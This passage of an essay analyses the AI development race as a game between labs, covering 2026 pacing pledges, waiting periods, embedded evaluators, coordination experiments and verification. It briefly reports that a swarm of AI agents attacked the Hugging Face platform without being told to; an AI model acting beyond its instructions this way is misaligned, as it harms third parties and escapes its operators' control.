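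The believer's position is better if it doesn't know what its rival thinks. If it sees a 20% chance that the rival is another believer who will hold back, that is enough reason to hold back itself at C = 20, but not at C = 5, where the threshold is 52%. The rival has to expect the same of it, because two believers who each take the other for a sceptic will race.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), players may also disagree about how much they have to spend to reach a given level of safety. A developer that thinks safety is cheap could accept every warning about how bad a catastrophe would be and still think its own race fairly safe.

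The most optimistic developer may also matter more than the average one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome for all. It adds that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. People who think the work is too dangerous are also more likely to leave it to others, which could make the remaining developers less cautious as a group.

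Lab leaders' public statements don't settle which game they think they are in. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has called it "not zero" and Demis Hassabis "definitely non-zero". With W at 1, a leader who believes the risk is 10% is in an assurance game if C is above 4, while a leader who believes it is 1% is in one only if C is above 49. A leader may also have more at stake in winning than the public does. According to a 2023 essay in *Time*, most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a great deal.

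Roussel and colleagues accept that perceptions drive decisions and argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, a statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. They also point to the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit and to the government safety institutes that followed.

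This is good evidence that concern has spread, but it does less to show that the race has become an assurance game. Most of it shows that people consider a catastrophe possible. The argument depends on decision-makers thinking a catastrophe is bad enough and likely enough to outweigh the value of getting ahead. The company heads who signed the statement kept building AI, which they might do in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Roussel and colleagues themselves say that competition still dominates, and they leave differences in belief for later work.

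A player's position in the race may influence their choices as much as the danger does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development scores more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. A developer that is behind may be thinking about the gap, whereas the models assume it is thinking about r.

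So the objection is right that nobody can infer from the real risk alone that developers will hold back. It is weaker as a defence of racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes between whether people are racing and whether racing serves their interests. Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The other cities' hurry doesn't by itself show that a city should want the biggest horse in its own square.

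If the real danger is high, a sceptic who races against a restrained rival is making a mistake by its own standards, and better evidence could correct it. In a true prisoner's dilemma, racing would not be a mistake by those standards. Both developers would have to accept the evidence, and each would have to know that the other had accepted it. Even the sceptic in the example expects 0.5 from mutual restraint and only 0.09 from mutual racing, so, like Sen's savers, it would vote for a rule that bound everyone.

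## Are all the developers in the same game?

No frontier developer has yet had to choose whether to hold back while sure that its rivals would, so nobody has directly observed which game any of them is in. But between July and November 2026 the leading American labs said a lot about slowing down, and some of them made promises that didn't depend on what anyone else did.

### The July letter

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the resulting acceleration. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

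Some signatories added comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would help establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge would be useful in an assurance game, where each developer has to know that its rivals are willing to hold back and that they know it is willing too.

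Support for the open letter varied between companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a tally made when the letter was a day old. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI spoke of a need to pace development "at some point in the future".

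The letter is better evidence about employees than about companies. Signing it didn't commit anyone to anything, and researchers who would gladly accept a slower pace don't decide when the next training run starts.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published his first essay on the morning of 12 September and gave two reasons for thinking the pace had become too fast. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up AI research across the industry. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

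He proposed three steps. In the first, each company takes in embedded evaluators, outside experts who have roughly an employee's access and can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, but the other two can't happen without other companies and governments.

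The heads of three rival developers replied the same day, as Berkowitz reports.

| Who replied | What he said | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is right but the details need work | Nothing |

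*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the full text of Altman's reply, in which he called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that "we will do the same". He also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Musk had changed his position the most, since he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but his three words of praise don't commit him to anything.

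That night David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. He told them that they were the frontier, so the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wanted them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or a government approval process in return. If they didn't slow down by themselves, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit them.

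Sacks's test would work if holding back were the dominant strategy for every sincere developer, as it is in Harmony. But in an assurance game, a sincere developer races when it expects the others to race, so it could fail the test.

His claim about the labs as a group is better supported. If the four labs whose leaders agreed that Saturday really are the frontier, they mostly need assurance about one another, and they can provide some of it themselves. Altman seemed to accept this. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

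The first essay also has a less flattering explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in front may benefit from a common speed limit, because the limit also slows the companies trying to catch up. That would make R high for Anthropic for commercial reasons, largely regardless of whether Amodei is sincere about the danger. The same limit might be worth much less to a company in third place, so a leader's enthusiasm is a poor guide to what the others prefer.

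### What Anthropic has done alone

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also set out five principles for a law and announced two further steps that Anthropic would take on its own.

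One of Anthropic's two steps is a waiting period, a promise that Häggström (2026) quotes in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model in research on making future models more capable. The other step is to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

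Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on everyone. Anthropic will wait two weeks on its own, and would wait two or three months if other developers had to do the same. A developer in an assurance game might behave this way, taking a small risk alone and offering to take a larger one if others are bound too. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would support the same law, since it also prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. The two would behave differently once the law was in force if nobody was checking whether they complied.

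The steps that Anthropic takes alone would reveal more if they required a large sacrifice. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delays they would cause. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low, and each estimate is the middle of a wide range.

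Critics drew different conclusions from these numbers. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction and saw some value in practising a waiting period. Häggström had compared the first essay's proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he changed the lower speed in his comparison to 85 km/h.

Investors weren't alarmed either. Anthropic had gone public by then, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Many things can move a share price in one morning, but the rise doesn't suggest that shareholders saw the news as a costly sacrifice.

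Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, at many points for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the record mixed: some choices cost Anthropic money in the short term, but in other cases it didn't do the right thing. He also objects to Amodei's "race to the top", the strategy of showing that responsible practices are possible so that competition for staff and customers leads other companies to adopt them. Amodei says that this works better for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic is therefore also racing to superintelligence, and its rivals respond by joining both races. If he is right, a developer with the best intentions can still make its rivals less confident that anyone will hold back.

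The release of new models is a delayed sign of whether a developer has decided to slow down. In a comment on the July letter, Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected riskier models every couple of weeks at the pace of the time. But a model released in October may have finished training before its developer promised anything, and Anthropic's delay in pretraining would affect only models released after January.

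### A lead to spend

Competition with China also limits Amodei's promises. In a passage from the first essay that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead the Chinese Communist Party's projects, because any further slowdown would let those projects pull ahead.

Suppose the American labs are nine months ahead of China. They could agree among themselves to delay by six months and still be three months ahead, whatever China did, so they would need assurance only from one another. If they delayed by twelve months, they would end up three months behind unless China slowed down too. On this view, the labs can use their lead to work on safety without having to trust anyone abroad, as long as the delay is shorter than the lead.

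The American lead may not leave enough time for safety work. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. He would resume, slowly, only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

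Anthropic's stated preferences towards China look different from those towards OpenAI. In its scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing AI, and that their advantage in computing power makes this possible. Amodei's third step combines safety talks with China and continued export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips. Mutual restraint on these terms would keep China behind. Chinese leaders might well prefer an open race to that. If so, their payoffs would be those of Deadlock, and no amount of assurance would persuade them to accept, though different terms could.

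One of Amodei's arguments bears on whether T exceeds R. According to ABC News, he wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety. He compared it to treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Someone who believes this has the preferences of a player in an assurance game, because they think the extra speed isn't worth its danger even for the side that has it. But Amodei is describing a modest slowdown that both sides accept. A developer could agree with him about that and still prefer to race against a rival that had stopped altogether.

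A single company can be in an assurance game with one rival and a different game with another. People who ask which game the AI race is may therefore be asking about several games at once.

### Clauses about rivals

The labs had written conditions of this kind into their safety policies well before September. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI has to be satisfied that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival.

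Google DeepMind argued more generally in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that some precautions do little for society unless the whole field takes them, so Google's own adoption of them may depend on what others do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without such safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

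These clauses only cover what a company will do if a rival races. Racing is the best reply to that in both games, so the clauses do not show that the companies are in an assurance game. None of the three commits a company to do more if its rivals become more careful. Such a commitment would be better evidence, because the two games differ in the best reply to a careful rival.

OpenAI's last condition helps in one way, because a company that must stay more protective than its rival can't lower its standards to match its rival's. If two companies both kept to such a rule, neither could undercut the other, so they couldn't push each other's standards down step by step. The rule wouldn't restrain a third company that had never adopted it.

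### Why "we will slow if they do" proves little

Suppose a developer is in the prisoner's dilemma with R = 4, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0. If it persuades its rival to hold back, it races anyway and its payoff rises from 2 to 5. A developer in the assurance game, where T is 3, would hold back too, and its payoff would rise from 2 to 4. Both gain from being believed, though the one that would break its word gains more, so each has reason to say that it would slow down if the others did.

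A developer that says "we will slow if they do" also needn't do anything while its rivals are racing. If it thinks they will go on racing, it can gain goodwill from the promise without expecting to have to slow down.

The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1990 that an agreement to hold back may not settle the matter, even when it is common knowledge that A and B are both in an assurance game. In his example, R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0, so each needs to be 87.5% sure that the other will hold back. Neither would want to break the agreement if the other kept it.

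Aumann thought an agreement to hold back should change nothing. If A doesn't trust B and has already decided to race, A would still like B to hold back, because A then gets 8 instead of 7. So A would propose the agreement whether or not A meant to keep it, and B learns nothing from hearing A agree. B can work this out, and A knows that B can.

The argument depends on T being greater than P. In Rousseau's hunt the two are equal, so a hunter gains nothing by luring the others to their posts, and they have some reason to believe him if he says he will stay. AI developers have less reason to believe each other, because a developer that races does better against a restrained rival than a fast one whenever the rival's restraint improves its chance of winning. In this reference's model it always does, so T is always greater than P.

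People are less suspicious than Aumann's reasoning implies. Gary Charness tested a game of this kind in the laboratory in 2000 and found that messages helped players coordinate when the sender wrote the message before choosing, but helped much less when the sender had already chosen. Perhaps announcing a plan makes people more inclined to carry it out. Leaders of AI labs also have reputations to lose and will have to deal with each other again. So their words probably count for something, but not enough to reach 87.5%.

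### How people behave in a small race

Conduct might be more informative than words. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how 338 people played a game of this sort. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited them online and paired them off, with each person playing a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

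A player earned 1 point in a round when both played Safe and 2 when both played Unsafe. When they differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Each round on its own was therefore a Deadlock. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 each in a tie, but a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

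If players had been limited to choosing Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, the three groups would have faced these payoffs over a whole race. The last column gives the percentage of people's choices after the first round that were Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56% |
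| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56% |

The game would have been a prisoner's dilemma at maximum risks between about 13% and 51%, but the experiment had no group in that range. The assurance threshold is 68% in the second row and only 3% in the third, yet people in those two groups were unsafe equally often. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that the higher risk would make people safer, but it didn't. Their other main prediction, that people's general attitude to risk would matter, also failed.

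Part of the explanation may be that players had more than two options. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who is always safe gets 59 against an opponent who is also always safe. A player who is unsafe just once against that opponent wins by half a step, with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99. So players still had an incentive to cheat a little even where all-out racing was a terrible idea, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a small cut in safety was worthwhile and a large one wasn't. A developer could likewise be in an assurance game if the alternative to restraint is an all-out race, and in a prisoner's dilemma if the alternative is to cut a week from testing.

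The other player's last choice did seem to matter. Among people who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. But Fernández Domingos and Han found this only when they looked for other patterns after their predictions had failed. In the statistical model they had registered in advance, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

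The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker still. When both players had just been safe, being a step further ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This was significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). Among players who had just been unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again. These results are weak grounds for concluding that a laggard will cut corners and a leader won't.

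The experiment also leaves out the harm that one developer's carelessness could do to others, which is what people fear most about AI. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The players were members of the public competing for a few pounds, and they didn't answer to shareholders or generals.

If the main pattern is real, people tend to match what a rival has just done. That fits an assurance game, but it also fits a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players often copy the other's last move. So even a developer that visibly slowed down when its rivals did might still prefer to be the only one racing.

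### When rivals can't tell

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this uncertainty in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Each state is either a security seeker, with the preferences of an assurance game, or an expansionist, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each knows its own type but not the other's. Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to the other being a security seeker.

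Suppose a willing developer has the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, and an exploiter has the same payoffs except that T is 5 instead of 3. An exploiter always races. A willing developer should hold back only if its trust is at least two thirds and it expects a willing rival to hold back too. If each side's trust is 60%, both race, whatever their type. If that figure is accurate and the two types are independent, 36% of these races are between two willing developers, each of which would have held back if it had known the other was willing.

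Both sides need to be well informed. Suppose A is 90% sure that B is willing, but knows that B sees only a 50% chance that A is willing. B will race out of fear, so A should race too. Even complete knowledge of B's intentions wouldn't help A, because B is the one that lacks information.

Racing then lowers trust further. Suppose A starts with 60% trust in B and thinks a frightened but willing B would race half the time, while an exploiter would always race. When A sees B race, its trust drops to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%. A has reasoned correctly, but if B was only frightened, A is now further from the truth. Still, exploiters race more often than willing states do, so Kydd doesn't conclude that conflict is usually a misunderstanding. For the same reason, outsiders who see a conflict should also lower their trust in those involved.

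His remedy is a first step large enough to deter an exploiter but small enough for a willing state to risk. In a simplified version of his two-stage game, A and B play once for part of the stakes and then again for the rest, and anyone who holds back in the first stage is trusted in the second. Suppose trust is 50%, which is too low for cooperation in a single game. By holding back in the first stage, an exploiter gives up an average of 1.5 times that stage's share of the stakes. It then gains an average of 1.5 times the remaining share by exploiting a trusting rival in the second stage. An exploiter therefore benefits from pretending whenever the first stage is less than half of the total. A willing developer loses 0.5 times the first share and gains 1 times the second, so it will take the risk as long as the first stage is no more than two thirds of the total.

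If the first step is between a half and two thirds, only willing developers hold back at first, and when two of them meet they can trust each other afterwards. If the first step is smaller, exploiters hold back too, so holding back no longer shows which developers are willing.

Anthropic's 14 days are a weak signal by this standard. By Lifland's estimates, they would set a developer back a few weeks in a contest over the most powerful technology there is. A company that meant to win whatever it took could easily accept that delay to be trusted.

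Embedded evaluators are more informative, because accepting them is riskier for a company that plans to break its commitments. Such a company would be letting in the people most likely to catch it, while a company that keeps its commitments gives up some secrecy and office space. For the signal to be reliable, evaluators would need to see training runs as well as finished models, and be free to report what they saw. The evaluators at Anthropic reassure everyone else, but Anthropic needs the same view of its rivals. Altman's promise to let evaluators into OpenAI therefore gives Anthropic more reassurance than his agreement about the pace.

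## How much assurance is enough, and what can supply it?

Evaluators inside OpenAI can reassure Anthropic about OpenAI, but Anthropic has other rivals too. In the assurance game with R = 4, T = 2, P = 2 and S = 0, a developer facing one rival needs to be 50% sure that the rival will hold back. If there are five developers and restraint pays only when all five hold back, a developer needs to be about 84% sure of each of its four rivals, assuming they decide independently, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about one half. A developer that is 80% sure of each should race, since the chance that all four hold back is only 41%.

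### Rivals who move together

Real rivals seldom decide independently, because they respond to the same laws, accidents and investors. If a developer is 80% sure that each of four rivals will hold back, the chance that all four do could be anywhere from 20%, if no two of them race at the same time, to 80%, if they always make the same choice.

A common cause can supply a lot of assurance. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a law against racing will pass. Each rival has a 95% chance of holding back if it passes and a 20% chance if it fails. The developer is then about 73% sure that any given rival will hold back. If the rivals decided independently, the chance that all four held back would be 28%. Because they all depend on the same law, the chance is 57%, which is enough. One rival's restraint can also make another more likely to race, since a lead is easier to win when most of the field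 has slowed down.

A developer needs less confidence if restraint pays even when some rivals race. With independent choices and a threshold of 50%, the figures are:

| Rivals out of four that must hold back | Confidence needed in each |
|---|---|
| All four | 84% |
| At least three | 61% |
| At least two | 39% |
| At least one | 16% |

In the lower rows, the developer can be tempted to free-ride. If three restrained rivals are enough and all four hold back, the developer's own restraint may not be needed either.

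Which row applies depends on which developers are close enough to the frontier to set the pace. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown in September. If Meta is too far behind to take the lead while the other developers slow down, they can slow down without it. Otherwise, they need it to slow down too.

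### What people do in experiments

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran the best-known experiment on large groups, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds. In each round, everyone picked a whole number from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group had picked, minus 10 cents times the player's own number. If everyone picked 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone picked 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who picked 7 when another player picked 1 earned only 10 cents.

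If every player picks either 7 or 1, picking 7 has the higher expected payoff only when the chance that all the others pick 7 is above 50%. With 15 others deciding independently, a player would need to be about 95% sure that each will pick 7. In the first round, fewer than a third of the players picked 7. Within a few rounds the lowest number in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of players were picking 1. But when two people played together repeatedly for the same payoffs, most pairs settled on 7.

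Talking helps provide assurance, especially if both sides do it. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and colleagues gave pairs of players a choice between a safe option worth 800 points and a risky one worth 1,000 if both took it and nothing otherwise. The threshold for taking the risk was therefore 80% confidence that the other player would too. Players changed partners every round, and their messages weren't binding. In the later rounds, players who couldn't send messages never both took the risk. When only one player in each pair could announce a choice, that player still didn't know whether the other believed it, and both took the risk 53% of the time. When both players could announce a choice, both took the risk 91% of the time.

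Cooper's players had little reason to lie, because the safe option gave them 800 points whatever the other player did. But a developer that races usually does better if its rival holds back, and Aumann distrusted promises made under such incentives. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton tested this in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001) and found, as Aumann's argument implies, that messages helped less when each player wanted the other to take the risk regardless of what they planned to do themselves.

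Pedro Dal Bó, Guillaume Fréchette and Jeongbin Kim combined data from eight earlier experiments on two-player games with data from a new one in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2021). More people took the risk when the assurance threshold was lower. But risk dominance did not reliably predict the majority's choice. In some games most people took the risk when it was risk-dominated, and in others most declined it when it was risk-dominant. So a threshold just under 50% doesn't guarantee cooperation, but lowering the threshold should help.

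Large groups can cooperate better if they start small. Roberto Weber found in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) that groups of 12 failed when they began at full size. Some groups that began as pairs and slowly added members kept cooperating at 12, provided that newcomers could see how the group had behaved. This is encouraging for a slowdown that begins with two or three labs. Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel (2016) found that large groups also cooperated fully when people could choose whom to play with, because members shut out anyone who didn't contribute. That remedy would help labs less, because refusing to work with a reckless rival doesn't protect them from the danger the rival creates.

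All these players were risking small sums, so the percentages probably don't carry over to AI. The effect of group size may, because when everyone must cooperate, each additional player is one more who might not.

### How a slight doubt can decide the game

Every example so far assumes that the players know the payoffs. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme dropped this assumption in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) and showed that, in two-player games with two choices each, even slight uncertainty about the payoffs can leave the risk-dominant equilibrium as the only reasonable outcome.

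Suppose a developer that holds back gets a payoff of 4 if the other also holds back and 0 if it doesn't, while a developer that races gets x either way. If x is between 0 and 4, this is an assurance game. Racing is dominant if x is above 4, and restraint is dominant if x is below 0. Neither developer knows x exactly, so each estimates it with a small error that the other can't see.

If A's estimate of x is 3.99, B's is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is nearly a 50% chance that it is above 4, in which case B will race. Holding back is therefore worth little more than 2 to A, and racing is worth about 3.99, so A races. B can work out that A races at 3.99, so B should race at 3.98, and the same reasoning continues downwards. It stops at 2, where a 50% chance of getting 4 is worth exactly as much as racing. The same reasoning works upwards from 0, where holding back is dominant,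 and also stops at 2. So both developers hold back if x is below 2 and race if it is above 2.

If x is 3, both developers will still race, even if both are sure that x is very close to 3 and that mutual restraint would give each of them a payoff of 4. They race because each worries about what the other would do with a slightly different estimate, and about what the other thinks it would do. At the cut-off, the assurance threshold is 50%, so in this model the threshold alone determines whether they cooperate.

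People don't reason through that many steps, and the laboratory evidence for this result is mixed. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels (2004) compared groups that shared the same information about payoffs with groups in which each person had a private estimate of them. People tended to switch at a cut-off, but both kinds of group behaved similarly. With shared information, the cut-off allowed more cooperation than Carlsson and van Damme's theory predicts.

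AI developers' estimates of the danger differ by far more than the slight errors the theory assumes, so it doesn't apply to them directly. It does suggest that even if every lab privately concludes that racing is a bad bet, each may still race because it can't tell what the others have concluded. A risk assessment that all of them have seen, and know the others have seen, would help more than private conclusions.

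### What each kind of assurance changes

If A pledges to hold back, B may think A more likely to do so, but A's payoffs stay the same apart from any damage to its reputation if it breaks the pledge. Katzke and Futerman therefore treat a public statement as a weak commitment device. They doubt that any realistic promise between states could change the payoffs enough when survival is at stake. In a prisoner's dilemma, B does best by racing even if it believes A's pledge.

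Inspection changes what developers can know. By itself it changes no payoffs, but a developer that catches its rival racing can start racing too. Let d be the probability of catching a racer early enough to do this, so that both then get P instead of T and S. With R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, the assurance thresholds are:

| Chance of catching a racer in time | Assurance game (T = 3) | Prisoner's dilemma (T = 5) |
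|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | None |
| 1/3 | 50% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 40% | 67% |
| 4/5 | 18% | 22% |

In the assurance game, any chance of detection, d, lowers the threshold because it limits the loss from trusting a rival that races. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspection has no effect until it catches at least a third of racers. Above that level, a developer that races risks losing its rival's restraint, and this risk turns the dilemma into an assurance game. Detection counts towards d only if it happens before the racer has built a decisive system.

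Penalties change the payoffs directly and can work in either game. In this prisoner's dilemma, the fine needed to make restraint dominant rises from 2 to 8 if regulators catch only a quarter of violations.

In an assurance contract, each party signs a promise that becomes binding only if enough others sign too. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they refund everyone who backed a project that missed its target. A developer that signs doesn't risk holding back alone, because if too few sign, nobody is bound and everyone races as before.

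Suppose the contract takes effect only if all five developers sign, and a court will then enforce it. If the other four sign, a developer gets R by signing and P by refusing, since its refusal frees everyone to race. If any of the others refuses, it gets P either way. Signing is never worse and may be better, even in a prisoner's dilemma, because the contract removes the option of racing while the others are bound. The contract can still fail if everyone expects somebody to refuse, since signing then makes no difference. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998 that the organiser pay those who sign if the contract fails, which gives each developer a definite reason to sign.

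If four signatures are enough, however, the fifth developer can refuse and race against four restrained rivals. Requiring every signature prevents this but gives each developer a veto. Treaty drafters face the same choice. The Paris climate agreement took effect once at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and some of them never have.

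Of the four, only pledges are useless in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspection needs someone who can respond in time, and penalties and assurance contracts need someone who can enforce them. The American labs have courts that could do this, but the United States and China have no court that could enforce an agreement between them.

### Can verification be far from perfect?

Katzke and Futerman argue that supporters of racing demand nearly perfect verification because they treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a state cheats only if it doubts the other's restraint, so verification just has to raise each state's confidence above the threshold.

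Their own example of the United States and China supports this. The United States starts out 80% sure that China won't build a superintelligence, and needs to be more than 90% sure. Suppose inspectors never raise a false alarm but sometimes miss a secret project. If they report finding nothing, American confidence rises above 90% as long as they would have caught more than 56% of secret projects, which is far from perfect detection.

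Other payoffs require more assurance. When T is 3.9 and R is 4, the threshold is about 95%, and a developer that starts out 50% sure of the other needs inspectors who catch about 95% of racers. Adding developers also raises the detection rate needed. With a threshold of 50%, two developers who are each 50% sure of the other need no inspection, but five developers with the same doubts about one another, who need everyone's restraint, have to catch about 81% of racers. So the claim seems right for two states that fear superintelligence much more than they want it, but it doesn't hold for every assurance game.

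Katzke and Futerman go further and suggest that showing they are rational might be enough for both states, since a rational state would have no reason to cheat. Macintosh's objection to Sen applies here, because two states that each know the other is rational can still both race.

Inspection also carries risks, which may explain why states so rarely agree to it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. An inspector who checks that a base holds no banned missiles also learns what it does hold, and where. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, both will prefer an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the interwar arms competition, the Cold War and the inspections of Iraq after the Gulf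 War.

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In later work that Katzke and Futerman use, Vaynman and Volpe consider how easily inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy. AI in general does badly on both counts. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would do better, because it needs enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nothing in the economy depends on superintelligence before it exists. A state could also keep the computers that train it separate from those that run its military AI. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or train with far less computing power.

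That argument suits a ban on superintelligence better than the slowdown Amodei proposes. To check a waiting period, inspectors have to know which model a lab's researchers are using and for what, and a satellite can't show them that. When the stakes are high, states may accept more exposure to avoid a disastrous race, but the secrets they would expose are also more valuable, because a rival could use them to catch up.

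Among companies under one government, the trade-off is milder. An outside evaluator can tell OpenAI that Anthropic has kept its word without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Under the accord, companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The accord creates no legal requirements.

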